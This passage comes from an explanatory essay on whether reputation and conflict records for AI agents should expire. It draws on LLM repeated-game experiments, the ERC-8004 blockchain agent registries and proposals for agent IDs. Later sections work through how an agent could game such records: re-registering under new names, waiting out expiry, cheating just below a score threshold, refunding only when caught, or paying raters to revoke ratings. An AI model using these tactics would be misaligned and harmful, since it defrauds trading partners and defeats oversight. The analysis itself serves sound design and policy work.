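When the prompt shows the last 80 rounds, a defection and the retaliation for it each stay visible for 80 rounds. A shorter window couldn't help Ann and Ben, who punished every defection they could see, but these agents did not always do so. With two rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperation in the third round of a trust game, and its stated reason was that this would disrupt the pattern. With 80 visible, it was still copying its partner's defections in round 256, and its reasoning identified no need to change.

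A long memory doesn't have to make an agent unforgiving towards occasional lapses. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) considers a partner who either always means to cooperate or always means to defect, when a share *ε* of moves goes wrong. After seeing *h* moves, an agent should still believe in the partner's good intentions if the number of defections *k* satisfies

*k* < ½[*h* + ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) / ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*)],

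where *P* is the probability of good intentions that the agent started with. Suppose *P* is 0.9 and one move in eight goes wrong. The agent should then forgive one defection in two moves, or up to 40 in 80, so ten scattered defections in a long record should do no harm.

A longer memory slows recovery from a long conflict. If every visible move is a defection, an agent that sees two rounds needs one cooperative move from its partner before it cooperates again, while an agent that sees 80 needs 40. The formula treats the partner's intentions as fixed, so it gives a move from 80 rounds ago the same weight as the last one. An agent that expected partners to change would give older moves less weight.

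Liu and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the content of the old rounds or only performing poorly because the prompts were long. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the strongest version of this treatment with the ordinary histories.

| Cooperation in the trust game | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 78 invented good rounds, then 2 real ones |
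|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

The prompts with 80 real rounds and those with 78 invented ones were equally long, so length alone can't explain the collapse in cooperation. The invented rounds also had less effect as more real rounds replaced them. With 40 of each, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 12 per cent of the time.

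Liu and colleagues call this treatment "memory sanitization", but it falsifies the record rather than deleting it. The invented rounds give a partner an excellent reputation, whereas deletion would leave it with none. All five models cooperated more when given the invented past than when given a plain two-round window, by more than 30 percentage points for three of them. The two-round window is the better guide to the effect of expiry. Among the credit schemes, China's is closest to the invented past, since it replaces an overdue mark with a normal one.

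Another test in the traveller's dilemma filled the old rounds with an invented mixture of full cooperation and full defection. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the invented rounds were all cooperative. Mistral-7B cooperated 29 per cent of the time with the mixture and 52 per cent with all-cooperative rounds. Old defections could therefore still reduce these models' cooperation even when the record also contained plenty of cooperation.

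### Short memories meeting long ones

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more than its partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the short-memory agent cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the long-memory agent 4 per cent. The mixed pair did better than two long-memory agents but worse than two short-memory ones.

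The second player always had the long memory in this test. The two players face different payoffs in the trust game, so some of the gap may come from their positions. Swapping the memories would have shown whether it does.

The short-memory agent also lost points because it was ready to cooperate. In this game, cooperating with a defector earns 0 or 2 points, depending on the player's position, while mutual defection earns 4. If only one side's record of a conflict expires, that side may keep making offers that the other rejects.

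In the three-player public goods game, Liu and colleagues describe a "social contagion" in which one agent with a long memory makes the others cooperate less. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups went from 47 to 28 per cent cooperation when one of the three agents was given a long memory. It doesn't fit those for Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose groups cooperated 83 per cent of the time when all three agents had short memories, 89 per cent when one had a long memory and 90 per cent when two did. Cooperation fell, to 46 per cent, only when all three had long memories.

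### The part played by written reasoning

When Liu and colleagues told agents to give only their move, the decline in cooperation with longer histories often disappeared. The most striking case was Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game. With 80 rounds visible, it cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100 per cent when it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use their written reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

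That case comes from a comparison that uses, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. In other cases reasoning helped. With the same 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell with or without written reasoning. Without it, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97 to 25 per cent, though the model may still have reasoned out of sight, since the GPT-OSS models are built to reason before they answer.

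Several models without reasoning behaved almost the same way at nearly every history length, cooperating throughout in one game and defecting throughout in another. This looks more like ignoring the record than forgiving what is in it. Ignoring the record works well between two copies of an agent that cooperates by default, but it would leave such an agent defenceless against a partner who defects.

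Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the relevant words in the stable pairs and 34 per cent in the others. The count is hard to interpret because the forward-looking list includes phrases about continuing to cooperate, which agents will use more when cooperation is going well.

The researchers tested the idea directly by fine-tuning Mistral-7B (training it further) on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen for their attention to long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. It also rose in games that the training examples didn't cover, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma.

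The transfer to other games shows that the model learned more than which move to make in the training game. But although the reasoning used for training was selected for its style, 98 per cent of it ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught a general habit of cooperating. Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out. They didn't test the tuned agent against a persistent defector. Useful forgiveness would let the agent resume cooperation after a conflict without letting such a partner exploit it indefinitely.

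### A sliding window as a form of expiry

A history length of two is equivalent to expiry after a very short retention period. In most of the pairs that did worse with long histories, cooperation was higher with a short period than with a long one. The experiment is therefore evidence that expiry can reduce grudge lock-in between two agents that keep meeting.

But the window hides good rounds along with bad ones. Liu and colleagues never removed only the defections, so their results can't show whether agents do better when good records outlast bad ones.

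The experiment also provides little evidence about deterrence. No agent had the task of exploiting its partner's forgetting, and partners always used the same model. An agent that defected every other round against a tit-for-two-tats partner would average 250 points in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, against 200 for mutual cooperation. A short window could make a partner easier to exploit like this, or it could make no difference if the partner punishes every defection at once. High cooperation between two copies of the same model could occur in either case.

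The choice of models limits the result too. None of the seven was a frontier model, and the one that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned was among the smallest. With only three runs per setting, chance could also have affected the results considerably. In the main experiment, groups of three GPT-OSS-20B agents with 80 rounds visible contributed 5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues report 21 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22, for the same set-up when they present the results for mixed groups. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a more demanding design, with 30 runs per condition and variations in how the prompt presents the game and the memory. Liu and colleagues gave the history in only one format, and a summary of the same rounds might have produced different behaviour.

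### Records that follow an agent to new partners

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents kept meeting new partners, as borrowers do. They played the same four kinds of game as in *The Memory Curse*, but different models also played each other. A score of 0 means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

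| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game, no record | 0.07 |
| Same partner, last three rounds visible | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, partner's last three rounds visible | 0.32 |
| As above, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

Shared records clearly helped, though less than a continuing relationship did. Binding contracts between the players worked better than either, scoring 0.80.

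Scores were slightly lower when agents could also see the records of earlier partners, although the gap is small compared with the variation in the results. Those records ought to help an agent tell punishment from cheating, because they show when a stranger defected only against a known defector. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may be bad at handling the extra information or the way the prompt describes it. Leaving justified retaliation off an agent's record may therefore work better than expecting partners to work out who started the conflict.

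In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the window from two to four rounds. When partners kept changing, agents cooperated more with shorter windows. When partners stayed the same, the length made no clear difference, and they note that Fontana and colleagues had found the same with earlier models. This is compatible with *The Memory Curse*, where five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma at any length above zero. The finding about changing partners needs more caution, because cooperation also rose when further rounds became less likely. The theory of repeated games predicts the opposite, so something other than the value of a good record may have driven the agents' choices.

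The agents defected between 80 and 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the last round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This result alone would suggest that expiry greatly helps an agent with a bad record, since partners would treat it better with an empty record than with a good one. But records were empty only at the start, when every agent was new. If some agents had empty records later on, partners might suspect them of hiding something.

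Hishiki and colleagues found a much stronger effect of memory when agents could choose whom they interacted with. They placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a two-dimensional space, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. Each agent remembered up to three past encounters with every other agent. In one version, the agents had personality scores that made some more agreeable or more anxious than others.

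| Past encounters remembered | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

When agents had personalities and remembered three encounters, the population scattered, and the average agent had fewer than three neighbours instead of about 18. Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with anxious or disagreeable personalities defected first and that distrust then spread through the others' memories. The agents' written reasoning about the past also became more negative as their memories lengthened.

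Agents without memory did best in Hishiki and colleagues' experiment but usually did worst in *The Memory Curse*, probably because Hishiki and colleagues always showed each agent what its neighbours were currently choosing. An agent without memory could still avoid or punish a defector, and could respond as soon as the defector changed its behaviour. Memory mainly added past defections for agents to hold against their neighbours.

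In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents decide whether to help a stranger when doing so leaves them worse off. No two agents meet more than once, so they can rely only on public gossip about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the result shows that gossip in ordinary language can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before they act.

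Gossip and ratings require somebody to judge whether an act was an offence, and language models may judge too leniently. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models tend to be "overly forgiving" when they assign reputations and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. If a model doesn't mark an act as an offence, changing how long records are kept will not help.

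## Whether records of conflict between AI agents should expire

Some AI agents already carry public records. ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose entries nobody can edit later. An agent registers an identity there, and the people and agents that deal with it can post ratings. The first of these registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains by mid-May.

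*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an early draft of the standard, lists permanence as a security feature, because the audit trail stays intact if nobody can delete an entry. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version, keeps this principle but lets raters revoke their ratings and lets anyone attach a response, such as proof of a refund. Xiong and colleagues explain that revoking a rating only marks it as revoked. The entry stays on the blockchain, although the registry's own average leaves it out. Few people seem to have revoked ratings at first, since *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings and no revocations. The standard does not remove ratings or reduce their weight as they age.

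### What a conflict record should contain

A rating alone says too little about a conflict. Suppose a freight company's booking agent takes a $500 deposit from a retailer's purchasing agent and never books the truck. A useful record of this invented dispute would look something like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | One running copy of the booking agent, on version 3 of its model, operated by the freight company |
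| What did it do? | Kept a $500 deposit and booked no truck |
| To whom? | The retailer's purchasing agent |
| When, and in response to what? | 3 March, with no earlier dispute |
| Who verified it? | The marketplace's arbitrator, from the payment data |
| What happened next? | The company refunded the deposit on 9 March |
| Who may see the record? | Future partners until it expires, and investigators after that |

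Hardly anyone verifies the ratings on existing registries, so a designer has to decide whether a record should exist at all before deciding how long it should last. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. Posting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent on the cheapest of the three blockchains, and the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Most reviewers' accounts also shared a source of funds with other reviewers' accounts, which suggests coordination.

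The "who acted" entry is harder to fill in for an AI agent than for a borrower. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, where an instance is roughly one user's session with its own history. The ID could link to past incidents involving that instance, that user, that version of the system or all its versions. The right link depends on what caused the incident. If version 3 has a fault, every copy of version 3 has it. If the freight company told its agent to keep deposits, the company will probably give the next agent the same instruction. If an outsider hijacked the agent with a malicious message, the other copies may be reliable, though perhaps just as easy to hijack.

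Whether an act was retaliation for an earlier one matters. Ann and Ben's feud would have ended if the record had left out justified retaliation, but not if entries had only expired.

### The case for expiry

Most of the argument for expiry is inferred from markets where people borrow and sell. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo showed that permanent bad records can eventually stop trade when sellers' quality changes, because a seller who has improved cannot prove it without a sale. AI agents can improve too, since their operators often fix them. If the freight company repairs its booking agent but nobody will deal with it, other companies lose a good supplier without knowing.

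Mistaken flags strengthen the argument for expiry, especially for agents, which have far more dealings than borrowers do. An agent might complete 5,000 dealings a day. If one dealing in 10,000 produces a false flag, an honest agent will get one every two days on average, and only 3 per cent of honest agents will still have a clean record after a week. A registry with permanent flags would have to ignore isolated ones or exclude nearly every agent.

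Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues found that agents often cooperated less when they could see a long history, which weakens the argument that agents can simply ignore outdated information.

Permanent public records also expose the people behind the agents. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) objects that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public map of which agents deal with which clients. A competitor could use this map to identify a company's suppliers. The paper proposes a privacy layer that lets an agent prove a claim about itself, such as an audit score, without revealing the dealings behind it. This would address the privacy problem but would not help an agent whose record is bad.

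Evidence in an agent's favour can also go out of date. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss certificates that an auditor could issue about an agent's behaviour, and note that claims about future behaviour may become outdated the longer the agent runs. They leave open when an auditor should revoke a certificate.

### The case for permanence

De Rossi and colleagues want an intact audit trail, which can help investigators. In a scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, a user sets up an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. Each sub-agent's ID contains a link to the original agent, and the phone company stores the ID with the call data. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the user. If the phone company had deleted the links after a few weeks, each call might have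 looked like an isolated incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that the right storage period may vary by field, as it does for financial records, and they do not ask for permanent storage.

An AI agent's record may also stay accurate for longer than a person's. Unlike the effects of an illness or a divorce, a fault in unchanged software does not fade. If version 3 of an agent wrongly kept deposits last year and still runs on the same instructions, the old incident is nearly as informative as a new one.

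The hardship that moved Congress and the European judges also has no obvious counterpart among AI agents. Jorge needed somewhere to live, whereas the owner of a booking agent that nobody trusts loses some business and can replace the agent. A small firm that depends on one agent could still suffer badly, but a registry could protect it by correcting false records instead of deleting true ones.

Expiry could also weaken deterrence. In Li and Lukyanov's model, erasing even one stigma in ten sharply reduced cooperation. Deleting the record of how a dispute started could also prolong it, if Acemoglu and Wolitzky are right that a group that knew it had started a feud would offer peace at once. Both points are inferences from models of people, and Li and Lukyanov's model doesn't include mistaken flags.

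Most of these arguments support keeping the record somewhere but don't justify showing it to every future partner. Deterrence requires that partners see it, but only for long enough that the penalty outweighs the gain from the offence. The point about unchanged software is the exception, because hiding a fault that still exists leaves partners worse informed. That point supports removing a flag when the software changes rather than on a fixed date.

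### Where the comparison with credit breaks down

A borrower whose circumstances have changed after seven years is still the same person, but an operator can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight without changing the agent's name. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest changing the system's part of the ID when the underlying model changes. A fine-tuned system would get a new ID linked to the old one. A saved session that a user reloads would keep its old ID, because past incidents could help explain what the agent does next.

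With such links, a partner could see that version 4 has a clean record but version 3 does not. How much the old incident should count depends on whether the update fixed its cause, which the version number doesn't show. If every update cleared the record, an operator could clear it after each theft by changing one line of the agent's instructions. An independent test showing that the fault was fixed would be a better reason to clear the record.

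An operator may not need an update to escape an agent's record if new names are easy to get. Xiong and colleagues found one Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can drop their whole record and start again. It took a flag that excluded her for six rounds to deter the trader who could gain 4 by cheating. If she can return under a new name the next day, she loses nothing from the flag, however long it lasts. The only way to deter her then is to treat newcomers as badly as known cheats, so every honest newcomer also has to wait six rounds.

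If agents can easily replace their names, a permanent record is therefore as weak as a short one, and the retention period hardly matters. It matters more when names are hard to replace. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The public need not see who that is. A trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it only to authorised parties, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that security breaches could expose users and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

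People can also trade names. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a cheat could buy one with a good record. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make them non-transferable to prevent such sales. Lending a name is harder to prevent, but Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate to do it because the borrower could do lasting damage to the name's reputation. If records were kept only for a short period, the damage would not last as long and lending would be less risky.

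Private copies are a bigger problem for expiry among AI agents than in credit, because a card company's own files cover only its own customers, while an agent can copy a whole public registry for very little money. Since no competing lender would choose to forget, as Elul and Gottardi argued, somebody would have to impose expiry, and it is hard to see who could do that on a public blockchain. A standard could at most leave old ratings out of its default summary, which would work only if most agents used the default.

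AI agents can also deal much faster than people. An agent with 5,000 dealings a day would have about 11 million during Britain's six-year period. If a patient agent earned $1 per dealing and could steal $10,000, it would have to miss about 10,000 dealings before the theft stopped being profitable, which would take two days at that rate. The retention periods in credit law are therefore no guide to the right length for agents, which depends much more on the gain from the offence and how fast the agent earns. A large theft by a slow agent might need to stay on record for years.

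The Swedish evidence on people's expectations suggested that many borrowers don't know when their flags expire, but an AI agent can read the rule and calculate the best moment to offend. It can also wait more easily than a person can. Somebody with a bankruptcy has to find a home during the ten years it stays on record, but an operator can switch off a flagged agent, run a different one, and switch the first back on when the flag expires.

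### When agents control their own records

Expiry follows a schedule that the offender cannot change, but agents may have some control over what partners see, for example by withholding a log or paying a client to revoke a rating. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models such control. In each period, strangers from two large populations meet in pairs, and each player's action produces a signal, such as a review. The player then chooses whether to erase the signal or add it to her record. Her next partner sees the record but not how many signals she has erased, how often she has played or when the visible signals arose.

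A player who can erase every bad signal never has to accept a worse reputation than she already has, so only the prospect of a better record can make her cooperate. The value of improving her record is limited. Suppose each act of cooperation lowers her payoff by 1, and the best possible record is worth 5 more to her than an empty one. Each act has to raise the value of her record by at least 1, so she will cooperate at most five times. That is half the games in a career of ten, but only one in 200 in a career of 1,000.

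Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived players in a prisoner's dilemma will almost always defect, however patient they are, even if erasing a signal slightly reduces their payoff. Very short-lived players also defect, because they won't play long enough to benefit from cooperating.

Some cooperation can survive between these extremes if a player loses less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. In Ann and Ben's game, a player who cooperates loses 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. Pei describes an equilibrium with "juniors", who have never cooperated, and "seniors", who have cooperated at least once. Seniors always defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, because they want to become seniors. If players live too long, there are so many seniors and so few juniors to exploit that becoming a senior isn't worth it. In Bill and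 Rose's cap game, a player who gives loses 1 whatever the other player does, and Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that survives small differences in people's payoffs.

Software can make an enormous number of deals under one name, so the bleak result for long-lived players may well apply to it. But the model assumes that players care only about their own payoffs and never meet the same partner twice, whereas regular trading partners could still punish each other directly.

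This is a warning about revocation rather than an argument against expiry itself, since a flag that the offender cannot erase for six rounds still penalizes her for six rounds. Pei was thinking of restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad Yelp reviews. The freight company could likewise offer the retailer $50 to revoke its rating, and ERC-8004's average would then exclude that rating. Anyone who read the full history could still see it, which is one clear advantage of marking entries as revoked instead of deleting them.

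Honest newcomers also lose when firms can erase records. In his earlier model, Pei found that customers who can see only good entries have to judge a firm by how many it has. A new firm has few, so customers distrust it. Limiting how much of a long good record customers can see helps only when honest firms are already common.

### Choosing a rule

A fixed cutoff is easy to understand and check, and an honest agent flagged by mistake knows when the flag will expire. It is also the easiest rule to exploit, because an agent can plan around the date or stay switched off until it passes. Counting dealings instead of days would stop an agent from waiting out its term, but a flagged agent that nobody will deal with could never finish. The count would have to include small or supervised deals that partners can accept at little risk.

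*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. If a marketplace capped a returning agent's first deals at $20, partners could try the agent without risking much money. These deals would also produce the fresh evidence that was missing in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market.

Gradual decay has no single date to plan around. Jøsang's beta score, a simple way of turning a record into a number, shows what decay gains and loses. If an agent has *r* good dealings and *s* bad ones on record, its score is

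(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with no record scores 0.5. Suppose every past dealing loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives. After a long clean run, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so *r* is 10 and the score is 11/12, or 0.92. A defection then reduces *r* to 9 and raises *s* to 1, which lowers the score to 10/12, or 0.83. The table compares this agent with one whose 100 good dealings keep their full weight.

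| | Weights fade by 0.9 | No fading, 100 good dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the defection | 0.92 | 0.990 |
| Score just after it | 0.83 | 0.981 |
| Share of the loss recovered after ten good dealings | 65% | 18% |
| Defections in a row that take the score below 0.8 | 2 | 25 |

Fading speeds up recovery, but it also removes the protection of past good conduct, so one false accusation hurts an honest agent more, at least for a while. However, an agent with a long, unfaded good record can exploit it to cheat. If partners require a score of 0.8, the agent in the right-hand column can cheat 25 of them in a row before anyone turns it away.

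Fading doesn't stop steady cheating. An agent that knows the formula can defect in one dealing in twelve indefinitely without falling below 0.8, much as Pei's seller cheated once per window. Without fading, the agent with the cushion could defect in one in five. An offence also loses 99 per cent of its weight after 44 dealings, which would take an agent with 5,000 dealings a day about 13 minutes. That agent could steal $500, then make 44 one-dollar sales to remove almost all of the theft's weight. A workable version would have to weight each dealing by its value and let serious offences fade much more slowly.

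Hiding a flag's age kept lenders cautious in Bhaskar and Thomas's model, but it would be hard to do among agents. An ERC-8004 registry stores ratings without dates, but the blockchain's history shows when each one was recorded, and any agent that checked a private registry daily could note when a flag appeared. The Swedish employment results are another reason to doubt that hiding a flag's age is a good idea, since an undated flag seems to have hurt people whose offences were minor. Those results come from human employers, though, and software may react differently to an unexplained mark.

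Clearing a record after restitution gives the offender a reason to repair the harm, as the German and Chinese repayment rules do. ERC-8004's responses could support this, because they let an agent attach proof of a refund to the complaint. But if refunding the exact amount clears the record, an agent can cheat without risking a loss. Suppose the booking agent keeps $500 deposits and its victims can prove it half the time. If it refunds the money only when caught, it gains $250 per attempt on average. Removing that gain would require it to pay at least $1,000 when caught, or to carry a flag for some time after paying. A neutral arbitrator should confirm the restitution, since a victim may agree to clear the record for a small payment.

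Under the remaining option, a record disappears from partners' view after a time but investigators keep it. Chan and colleagues leave room for this by distinguishing those who deal with an agent from auditors and regulators, and by suggesting that IDs reveal some information only to certain parties. This option preserves the evidence that supporters of permanence want and still gives a repaired agent a chance to cooperate again. It could also give agents less reason to wait for a record to expire before cheating again, if a new offence made the old record visible to partners alongside the new one.

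The main risk of archiving expired records is that whoever holds them will misuse them. The dispute over SCHUFA's old data shows that people object when a company keeps expired entries and doesn't make clear how it uses them. If operators could buy access to the archive, it would soon become a permanent public record again. An archive also needs a keeper with authority over who reads what, so it suits a marketplace or a regulator better than an open blockchain.

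For ordinary commercial disputes, a combination of rules seems easier to defend than any single rule. A neutral party would verify the offence and record it against both the agent and its operator. Partners would see the record for a period based on how much the offender gained, and the period would be shortened if the operator made restitution and showed in a test that the fault was fixed. Investigators would keep the record for longer. No experiment has compared this arrangement with permanent records, so the case for it rests on the models and on analogy. It would also have little effect where operators can change names freely.

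### Duties to keep logs

European law requires some of this evidence to be kept for a time. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). Organisations that deploy such a system must keep its logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). These obligations start on 2 December 2027 for one large group of high-risk systems. The original date was August 2026, but a change in the law postponed it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

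Credit law limits how long a bureau may show a default to lenders, while the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The two kinds of rule can coexist because the Act's articles on logging give an agent's trading partners no right to see the logs. A marketplace could hide a flag from partners after a month, but a company deploying a high-risk system would still have to keep the log for the other five. An ordinary booking agent may not count as high-risk, in which case these articles set no minimum for its logs.
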